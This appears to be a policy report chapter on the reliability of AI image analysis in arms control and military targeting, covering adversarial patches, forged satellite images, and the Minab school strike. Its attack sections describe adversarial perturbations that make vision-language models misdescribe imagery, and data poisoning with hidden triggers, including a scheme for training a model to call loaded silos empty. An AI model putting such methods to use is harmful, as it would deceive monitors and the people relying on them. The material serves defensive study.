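Researchers have designed printed patterns, or patches, that lower a detector's score for the object they cover or surround. The physical tests, from 2021 and 2022, led to opposite conclusions.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues put patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of cars, or laid strips on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. In their example images, the detector's scores fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss those cars. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would recover them but cause more false alarms elsewhere.

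Du and colleagues had complete knowledge of the detector and designed the patches for the street and car park where they tested them. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They drove a Jeep around a desert property in California and filmed it with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. The patches had to work in glare and dust, at changing distances, and in a place they were not designed for. The researchers found them "entirely ineffective" against four versions of a detector, but caution that they did not test systematically and judged some results by eye. They also point out that cheap camouflage and decoys already exist, so a patch is worth using only if it works better than they do.

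In newer digital tests, Woo and Lee pasted patches into existing images (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, 2026). The detector's mean average precision, a standard score that combines precision and recall, fell from 56 percent to between 4 and 11 percent. Random patterns of the same size cut it to between 20 and 40 percent, so much of the drop came from putting anything on or beside the cars. Simulated weather alone cut it to 34 percent. Woo and Lee also list physical results, which seem to come from Du and colleagues' experiment. On average, a patch reduced the detector's score to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal value, so the effect was much less consistent than one would expect from the example images.

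None of these tests used a satellite. At 30 centimetres per pixel, one of Du and colleagues' roof patches would cover about four pixels by three, too few to carry an intricate pattern. A state would need a much larger patch, such as one covering a hangar roof, which people could see. Adam Van Etten argues in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that although patches may fool a detector, other software can easily find them. *Background Attack based on Visual Concealment for remote sensing* acknowledges that people easily notice most existing physical attacks, and presents patterns meant to blend into their surroundings. Armed forces have reason to follow this work. *Counter AI methods against visual reconnaissance* (2024) calls finding ways to hide military units from AI an absolute necessity.

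For now, an analyst who looks at the image is a good defence against adversarial patches. An agency loses this defence if it shows its analysts only what a detector has flagged, because nobody will look at a vehicle the detector missed.

### Radar interference

A radar satellite detects very faint echoes of its own pulses. Each pulse spreads out on the way to the ground and again on the way back, but a signal from a transmitter on the ground travels only one way. A modest transmitter on the same frequency can therefore drown out the echoes and leave bright streaks across the image. A November 2023 report described strange electromagnetic interference over Crimea.

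Interference of this kind hides information without adding anything false. Analysts who know radar will recognise the streaks and may conclude that something nearby is worth protecting. That conclusion may be wrong, since an ordinary air-defence radar can cause streaks unintentionally. A VLM trained mostly on photographs might describe a streak as a road or a plume of smoke. More elaborate equipment can send back false echoes that look like real objects, which could mislead analysts as well as models. Deliberately jamming a monitoring satellite would have broken New START's promise of non-interference, which has lapsed.

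### Forged satellite images in the Iran war

Forgers can fake the satellite image itself, and such fakes spread widely on social media during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Early in the war, the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper aligned with the state, posted "before" and "after" images of what it said was an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. The German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the "before" image was a Google Earth picture from February 2025 of an American naval base in Bahrain. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reports another clue, a row of cars parked in identical positions in both pictures. The Australian news agency AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that Google's detection tool found SynthID,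 an invisible watermark that Google puts into images made with its AI.

Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images show damage there, including to the white dome in the forged picture. If a VLM had described the forgery as "a damaged American base", the description would have been true of the real base even though the picture was fake. An analyst who found that the description matched news reports might have taken this as confirmation that the picture was genuine.

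Fact-checkers exposed the other fakes in several ways:

- An image of burning oil fields in Qatar had the visible watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model, in one corner. The fire and smoke also looked wrong for a picture taken from orbit. A detection tool rated the image as likely AI-generated with 73 percent confidence, but DW warns that such tools raise false alarms.
- An account posing as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite intelligence company, posted a Qatari refinery with columns of smoke. The explosions were all at almost the same stage, because somebody had copied one plume several times. The real company does not post on X.
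- One image seemed to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground as a decoy. It contained gibberish coordinates and a SynthID watermark. Anyone who believed it was mistaken about a deception that had not taken place.
- In Niger, outside the Iran war, pictures showed an airport terminal on fire after a militant attack. The satellite company Vantor checked its own images and found no such fire.

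In most of these cases the forger made a mistake, such as leaving a watermark or copying a plume. Better forgers will make fewer mistakes, and some image generators add no watermark. Vantor's method does not depend on the forger's skill, but it requires a genuine image of the same place at about the same time. Such images became scarce during the war. Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, citing The Economist, reports that the satellite company Planet Labs held back high-resolution images of the region for two weeks. Companies had a good reason to restrict images, which was to keep armed forces from using them for targeting, but this left the public with little to check the fakes against.

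Governments with their own satellites can quickly check whether an image is forged. Forgeries are a greater danger to the small foreign ministries and international bodies that AI image analysis is supposed to help.

### Changes that people cannot see

In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler kind of alteration on VLMs. They took 500 pairs of small civilian images, each pair showing two different kinds of land, such as housing and a car park. They altered one image in each pair so that a model would describe it as if it were the other. No pixel changed by more than about 6 percent of the brightness range, and the researchers call the changes imperceptible. They had no access to the internals of the models they attacked.

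The table gives the share of images for which the attack succeeded, as judged by another AI model that compared the captions. Each range covers two tests on the same image pairs, with the images' roles reversed.

| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30–39% | 50–71% |
| GeoChat (built for overhead images) | 45–55% | 72–75% |
| TEOChat (built for overhead images) | 60–61% | 71–73% |
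| LLaVA-1.5 | 47–55% | 73–81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65–70% | 79–83% |
| InstructBLIP | 64–73% | 88% |

Without an attack, no model gave the attackers' description. In one example, attacked models described a residential area as a car park full of cars. The attackers chose these errors, unlike the hallucinations described earlier. The commercial model was the most resistant but still gave the attackers' description at least half the time, so keeping a model secret offers limited protection.

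These results come from small images of ordinary places, and GPT-5-mini is smaller and older than today's leading models. The attacker must also alter the file after the satellite has taken the picture. Hartnett and colleagues point out that an intruder inside a government's computer network could do far more destructive things. They make an exception for images that one organisation collects and another processes, because an attacker could alter them in transit. This exception covers a ministry that buys commercial images and sends them to a company's VLM. It also covers a joint test in which each government supplies images of its own sites, since a government could alter its images before handing them over.

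#### Signed images

A satellite operator can guard against both forgeries and invisible changes by signing its images. Software computes a hash of the file, as in Patton and Podvig's scheme for silo lists, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anybody with the operator's public key can check that the file is the one the operator signed. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so the check fails.

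Such records of an image's origin and later changes are called provenance, and they have practical limits. Cropping or compressing an image also breaks a simple signature, so users have to keep the original file. A screenshot on social media carries no signature, but a missing signature proves nothing while most genuine images also lack one. A government that operates its own satellite could sign a forgery. The most important limit is that a signature protects only the file. If a satellite photographs a wooden decoy of a missile launcher, the operator's signature on the image will still be valid.

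### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also interfere with a model before anyone uses it, by putting false or altered examples into its training data. This is called data poisoning. The simplest version teaches the model a general error, for instance by captioning many missile shelters as farm buildings. A more dangerous version creates a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. The model works normally until a particular mark appears in an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. At least three studies from 2022 and 2023 deal with hidden triggers in models for satellite images. There seems to be no documented case of a state using such a trigger against another state's monitoring.

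Ordinary testing is a poor defence against a hidden trigger. In a joint test like the one in the last section, a model with a trigger could score perfectly if none of the images contained the mark that activates it. Publishing a hash of the model would not help, because the trigger would already be in the model when the hash was made.

VLMs are more exposed to manipulated training data than detectors are. A government agency can have vetted staff label every image used to train a detector, though this is very expensive. VLMs learn from vast numbers of public images and captions that nobody has checked individually, and any state can publish pictures of its own bases with whatever captions it chooses.

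He describes two further attacks that leave the model's answers unchanged. One extracts information about its training images, which might be secret. The other uses the model's answers to build a working copy, which creates the same risk as sharing the model voluntarily.

### Whether AI favours the hider

He's wider argument is that arms control monitoring is a game between hiders and seekers, in which AI is "both a force and threat multiplier". Seekers adopt AI because human analysts are too few and overlook subtle patterns, but this gives hiders a new weakness to exploit. She recommends safeguards rather than giving up on AI: controlling access to data and models and checking their quality, building models that resist attack, improving the monitoring systems, sharing knowledge of threats, and planning for failures. Her account of what could go wrong is convincing, but she offers little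 evidence of how often attacks would succeed against a real monitoring system.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe an arms race over nuclear "(in)visibility". They give the technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons secretly a score P, and those that help others detect it a score D. The balance at time t is

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

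where RAI stands for "relative advantage index". It starts at 20 − 50 = −30, because they judge that detectors probably lead today. P then rises smoothly as commercial AI improves, while D rises in occasional steps, since governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis. The table gives the number of secret attempts that they expect to go undetected over ten years.

| P initially doubles about every | Usual detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades |
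|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

These figures are based on an assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year worldwide. If states try more often once the balance favours them, the figures in the last row rise to 1.44 and 0.90.

Allison and Herzog assume that once the hider is clearly ahead, 90 percent of attempts go undetected, or 0.045 a year. In the first row of the table, with the usual upgrades, the hider takes the lead after about 6.3 years and keeps it for the remaining 3.7, which gives 0.17. The results mostly reflect how long the hider leads, which depends on starting scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog also had to assume. They present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Its most useful lesson is probably that when the hider's technology is improving fast, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years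 reduces the risk more than doubling its size.

Allison and Herzog also worry that AI expertise and 3D printing will let a state build a bomb with fewer specialists in smaller workshops, which would be easier to hide. Satellite images cannot show what happens inside a small workshop, whether a person or an AI model analyzes them. No comparable advance will shrink a missile silo or a bomber, so their argument does not apply to the weapons that treaties such as New START limited.

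For those larger weapons, the seeker has several advantages, one of which is that the deceiver has to fool several kinds of sensor. An ordinary net may hide a truck from a camera, but radar can pass through some fabrics, and a thermal sensor may detect a warm engine. An inflatable missile that looks right in a photograph may reflect too little radar unless somebody adds metal to it. A pattern designed to mislead a model that analyses photographs is also unlikely to affect one that analyses radar. But a solid roof blocks cameras, radar and thermal sensors fairly well, and it is cheap and requires no knowledge of AI.

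Frequent satellite passes also make hiding harder. India's crews worked in the dark, when cameras could capture little, but today radar satellites could image them at work. Suppose a crew has ten hours of darkness and needs an hour to put everything back before each pass and another hour to set up again afterwards. One pass a night leaves eight hours for work, and four passes leave two. The crew could still finish, but it would need four times as many nights and would have to avoid mistakes on every one. At Pokhran, though, shifting sand might blur the tracks that radar can reveal elsewhere.

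Analysts can also re-examine archived images with newer models, so camouflage has to defeat both the models in use today and those in use ten years from now. Later detection matters a great deal for a silo field that a state intends to keep secret for decades, but little for a nuclear test or an attack, which will be over by then.

SALT I and New START banned deliberate concealment, so a new cover alone could justify a complaint, and analysts did not always have to work out what was under it. A model can detect a cover much more easily than it can identify a missile hidden beneath one. A future treaty could state that patterns meant to mislead image-reading software also count as concealment. Exceptions like New START's would still be a difficulty, because a state can always claim that a roof is there to keep off snow. These bans also bind only the states that agree to them, and India had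 signed no agreement with the United States that forbade it to use nets.

On balance, AI seems to help the seeker more than the hider when the weapons are large, fixed and must be kept for years, as long as people still check some of the images the model has not flagged. The hider has more of an advantage with small or mobile objects and brief events, though mostly for reasons that predate AI. Attacks on the models could shift that balance, and the seeker might not notice for a long time.

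### What cooperative displays teach a cheater

Morić and Korda's cooperative technical means could repeat what happened in 1995 many times over. The host learns from each request which site interested the other side, and from each follow-up question what looked wrong. A host that planned to cheat could vary its displays slightly and see which ones drew complaints. Over several years, it might learn a good deal about what the other side's model detects.

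How much the host state learns from an inspection request depends on why the inspecting state made it. If every request follows an alarm from the model, the host can study the site and work out what caused the alarm. If the inspecting state makes 18 requests a year and chooses 14 of the sites at random, only four requests (22 percent) follow an alarm, and the host cannot tell which. The random requests would use up most of the quota, but they would also let inspectors check sites where the model had missed something.

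How much a cheater gains from knowing what inspectors look for also depends on the display. Both sides have agreed on features such as an open silo door or a code painted on a bomber's wing, and people can read them without a model. Knowing that inspectors will look for the code helps a cheater little. The cheater could paint the same code on two bombers, but inspectors could catch that by asking to see every bomber at the same time. An alarm about "unusual activity" is different because the host does not know what triggered it and can learn something from each alarm.

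A host state could use displays to poison a model, because they would supply images with confirmed contents, which are scarce and valuable for training. The host could park the same harmless-looking truck beside every empty silo it opened, until a model trained on those images learned to treat the truck as a sign that a silo was empty. If the host later parked one beside a loaded silo, the model might classify that silo as empty. To reduce this risk, the inspecting state could choose the silos itself, vary the notice it gives, and train its model partly on images taken without the host's knowledge.

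## Old data and unquestioned outputs: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, while parents were collecting their children. The school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and Iran had made no visible attempt to disguise it. Eleven days later, the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible and had traced the strike to outdated targeting data.

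Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. According to AP, the London research group Airwars has confirmed the identities of 157 people, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reports at least 156. Iranian state media have reported 168 dead at one time and at least 175 at another. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died.

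The Pentagon had not published its report by late October. An officer from outside US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, submitted a version in April, and Central Command has held it since. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relays a Bloomberg story that officials would withhold it until after 3 November at the earliest. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from unnamed officials. President Trump has suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". The forgeries that circulated during the war make his claim easier to believe.

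### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found from satellite images that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the building and the base, the watchtowers near the building disappeared, and three public entrances opened. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

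The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. For the school, that agency was probably either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to one of The Washington Post's sources. The DIA's entry still labelled the school as a military target when Central Command's officers used the entry to produce coordinates. Another source told the newspaper that the building was listed as a factory, and a third mentioned an arms depot in the area. The sources disagree about what the Americans thought the building was, but none describes an entry that identified it as a school.

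At least one analyst had noticed the change. The analyst made a note in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

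The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, and a commercial image from 2018 already showed the painted walls and a football pitch. Newer images might therefore have made little difference unless someone looked at the building and asked whether it was still part of the base.

Cohen's sources told him that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that they did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The warnings apparently concerned the age of the data, so they would not have identified the building as a school.

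Other safeguards were weak or missing. American doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, told AP that the list was known to be out of date and that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped updates to it. An official told NPR that Central Command had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties (Bowman and Brumfiel, 2026).

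The UN investigators rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. They found that the United States aimed at the school building itself, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). This is consistent with the outdated entry, which would have led an attacker to target the mislabelled building, but it does not show that anybody involved knew the building was a school. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the investigators' view that American forces acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that recklessness is enough to make a serious violation a war crime. The laws of war also require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target.

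### People, software or the institution

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, cited unnamed former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. They blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also doubted that new technology was the cause.

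Bloomberg reported in September that investigators cited old images, poor intelligence and overreliance on AI. The AI system was Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence software. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the internal review. They said military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026), relaying the American reports, said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence.

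These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Semafor's sources explained how the wrong entry got into the database, while Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught it. Both can be right, because people left the entry uncorrected for years and others then trusted a system that drew on it. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on why the error wasn't caught, since its sources had worked on the review and Semafor published before the investigators had reported. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and an officer who had failed to check a target would have an interest in blaming software. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes too far, since his summary of Bloomberg's findings lists old intelligence and staff cuts as causes alongside AI.

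Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are harder to reconcile. Better flags might have prevented the strike if staff relied on Maven to identify old data, but another flag might have made no difference if commanders were already bypassing such warnings. Different people may have made these two mistakes at different stages. The unpublished report presumably covers this, but until it is released, outsiders can't tell which failure mattered more.

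Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon is responsible whatever part AI played. She points to two American strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, that killed at least 42 and 10 people respectively after misidentifications. Under a 2022 plan, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, but Hegseth then dismantled the programme. Her argument explains more of the known facts than either of the others, because the uncorrected entry, the optional vetting and the bypassed warnings all concerned how the Pentagon organised its work. It is less useful for deciding how much to trust a particular piece of software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence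 but moved it into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it.

No public evidence shows that a VLM hallucinated anything about the school. Maven includes a multimodal language model, Anthropic's Claude, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, and Albergotti describes it as summarising documents.

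The lack of evidence does not rule out such an error, because the armed forces may not keep the records that would reveal one. After an American strike in Iraq killed a student in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether particular strikes had relied on machine learning. To find a hallucination, an investigator needs the image, the prompt and the model's answer, all saved at the time.

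### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

American forces had made a similar mistake without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. The CIA had the intended target's correct street address but not its position on the map. An officer estimated the position from the pattern of house numbers on nearby parallel streets and chose a point about 300 metres from the right building. The military then checked the location against its databases of protected sites. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases still had its old address, so the check found nothing wrong. One intelligence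 officer suspected a mistake and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". The New York Times recalled the remark in its report on Minab. In both cases the weapons hit the building the planners had chosen, and a database entry was years out of date.

In Belgrade, though, the planners started with the wrong location, whereas in Minab they had the right location but the wrong description of it. A current photograph would have helped much more in Minab, because a school with a painted playground does not look much like a naval depot from above, while an embassy and an arms agency's headquarters can both look like ordinary office buildings.

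Checking several databases did not help in Belgrade because they all had the same gap. Similarly, a second model does not help if it makes the same error as the first. Software that gathers many sources on one screen may make this problem worse, because a user who sees the same label in five places cannot easily tell that all five copied it from one entry.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish between errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Central Command's staff may have made both kinds of error, by trusting Maven's recommendation of the site and by assuming its data were current because nothing was flagged.

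Crootof's military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. She writes that the ship's combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and that the crew trusted the icon despite contrary data. But the Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. Trust in the system therefore cannot explain the whole error, and stress and the expectation of an attack must have contributed.

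Experiments can separate these causes better than accident reports can. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

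Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested the effect in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After making a first judgement, many participants received a suggestion that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and they could then change their answer. Some were also told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

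People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Harder tasks and a more favourable description of the adviser also affected how readily people changed their answers. The participants were members of the public, so the results are only a rough guide to how trained analysts behave. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make an analyst's judgement worse than no introduction.

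Holbrook and colleagues (2024) put people under more pressure in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilian allies. They then classified one of the images from memory and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot gave its opinion after each first choice. Its opinions were random, but when it disagreed, people reversed their choice 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Deferring to another opinion could be reasonable, since they could not look at the marked image again, but they were wrong to trust a robot that had given them no reason to think it was reliable.

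Expertise gives only limited protection against automation bias. Radiologists do work much like an imagery analyst's, and Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 of them in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of scans they graded correctly.

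| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still missed over half. If a targeting system mislabeled 20 of 1,000 sites, reviewers who performed like the most experienced group would miss 11 of the errors, and reviewers who performed like the least experienced would miss 16. Real rates could be quite different, because grading a scan means choosing among several similar categories, while a school differs from a depot in more obvious ways.

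Written advice, which is closer to what a VLM produces, can also mislead people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others.

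AI can improve or worsen human judgment, depending on the model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 clinicians were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure. On their own, they were right 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If those figures held for military imagery, a model would improve a command's accuracy on average only if it behaved like the biased one less than about a fifth of the time (2.9/14.2). The command would need to know how often that happens on the images it analyzes.

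### When human review catches errors

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The experiments suggest that a human decision is a weak safeguard by itself. Its value depends on how much time the reviewers have, what they can see, and whether they can stop a strike.

#### Time for each item

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing each one for an hour would take 125 analysts about one eight-hour day. The New York Times reports that the DIA and NGA have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military commands, so a review on that scale seems possible over several days. Seven analysts could review the whole list in a day at three minutes per target, but three minutes is hardly enough to find an older image and compare it with a new one.

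The review could have been done before the war, because a school building does not move and this one had been separate from the base for about ten years. Albergotti's sources described a human check in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. It makes sense to look for people or vehicles near a target then, but a description that is a decade old should be caught earlier. For mobile launchers, there may be no alternative to a hurried check. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or over 340 a day, so the time pressure continued after the opening attack.

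Software can save time by flagging entries for people to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target entries are out of date, and a program that compares old and new images flags 16 of those 20 along with 5 percent of the rest. Analysts would have 65 entries to check, about one in four of them out of date. At an hour per entry, eight people could finish in about a day. The share of useful alarms is far higher than in the treaty example of 1,000 monitored sites, because outdated database entries are probably much more common than treaty violations. The program would still miss four outdated entries, and analysts who assumed that every unflagged entry was sound would repeat the omission error.

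After the strike, according to Erfan, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. This could have caught the mismatch at Minab, but it could also give staff more reason to assume that someone or something else has done the checking.

#### The original image

A reviewer who sees only a label, a set of coordinates and a recommendation has nothing to check them against. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information and no older photographs for comparison would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They needed a current image, an earlier one and the date of the label. A link to public maps would also have helped, since the school had a "years-long online presence", according to Just Security.

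Showing reviewers which part of an image influenced the model is a weaker safeguard. Jabbour and colleagues gave some clinicians a picture highlighting the areas the model had used. For the biased model, these areas were sometimes plainly irrelevant, yet the model still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without the highlighting, a difference that could be due to chance. A VLM's written explanation could be more persuasive than a highlighted picture and no more reliable, especially if the VLM's prompt included the label "naval facility".

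Reviewers should therefore record their own reading before they see the label or the model's answer. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people chose first and still deferred to the machine, so the first answer also has to affect the final decision. One way to ensure this is to send every disagreement to another analyst, who sees both readings without knowing which came from the machine. This takes extra time only when the two readings differ.

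#### Freedom to disagree

The officer who doubted the Belgrade target could make telephone calls but could not halt the strike. At Minab, according to CNN's sources, commanders could override the warnings. A stricter rule would automatically remove a target from the list once its entry passed a certain age, until a named person had confirmed it from a recent image. Some legitimate strikes would then come late. The delay usually matters little for a fixed building at a naval base, but it could be very harmful if the target were a missile launcher about to fire. The rule would therefore need exceptions, and in a war commanders would be tempted to use them often.

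Analysts also need to be able to disagree without being punished. Cohen reports that the White House and Hegseth were furious when a DIA assessment in 2025 contradicted the president's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. Cohen's sources connect that episode to the decision not to order the usual detailed intelligence review after Minab. A US official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review.

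A command can measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and recording how often screeners notice them. A targeting staff could plant 50 false entries, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, in a practice list of 1,000. If reviewers found ten, their catch rate would be 20 percent, and the commander would know that human review at that speed misses most such errors. The staff could then repeat the exercise with more time for each entry, or with the model's recommendation hidden, and see which change raised the catch rate.

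Treaty monitoring can meet these conditions more easily. In the earlier example, an agency had about five alarms a week, so an analyst could spend a full day on each. The greater danger may be boredom, because nearly all the alarms are false and an analyst who has dismissed 200 in a row will be inclined to dismiss the next. Planted violations would help with that too, by giving analysts something to find.

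## How a wrong reading could lead to an accusation or an attack

At Minab, outdated intelligence led to a strike in a war that had already begun. A graver worry is that a wrong reading could turn a dispute into a war, or a small war into a large one. The argument for this has five premises:

1. A model produces a false reading, for example that missile launchers have left their base when they have not.
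2. The reading survives review.
3. It reaches political leaders as fact, without the doubts that analysts had about it.
4. The leaders act on it, by making an accusation or ordering an attack, before anyone can check it.
5. The other side responds in kind.

All five steps have to happen for a false reading to end in retaliation, so one working safeguard can prevent it. But a crisis tends to weaken every safeguard at once. If a crisis tripled the chance of each of the last four steps, a false reading would be 81 times as likely to end in retaliation (3⁴).

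In a treaty dispute, the fourth premise is the weakest, because leaders usually have months or years to check. In a crisis they have less time, so the fourth premise is much stronger and the fifth is the weakest.

### From the model to the leaders

The first premise has the best support, since every kind of VLM described so far makes mistakes. In the example of 1,000 monitored sites, about ten of the year's 260 false alarms would fall within any two-week crisis. Most would be harmless because they would involve minor things, such as a shed that doesn't exist. The argument depends on a false reading that looks like a serious breach or preparation for an attack.

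Evidence is mixed on whether human reviewers would catch a wrong reading. Automation bias makes reviewers miss errors, but an analyst who opens the image can often see whether a launcher is there. Reviewers are less likely to catch mistakes about purpose. If the launchers have left their base, a reviewer cannot tell from the image whether they are on an exercise or preparing to fire.

The third premise held before the Iraq war, when uncertain inferences reached the Security Council as "sure signs". But it does not always hold. In 1984 American officials said only that a Soviet radar was "almost certainly" a treaty violation (Gertz, 1985, *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*), although they turned out to be right.

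This premise could be more likely to hold if agencies also use language models to summarise reports. If a reading passes through three summaries, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping the word "possibly", the word would reach the leader only about half the time (0.8³), even though no person decided to remove it.

### Treaty disputes and the Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Its two buildings were about ten storeys tall, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed their discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar stood far inland, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edge.

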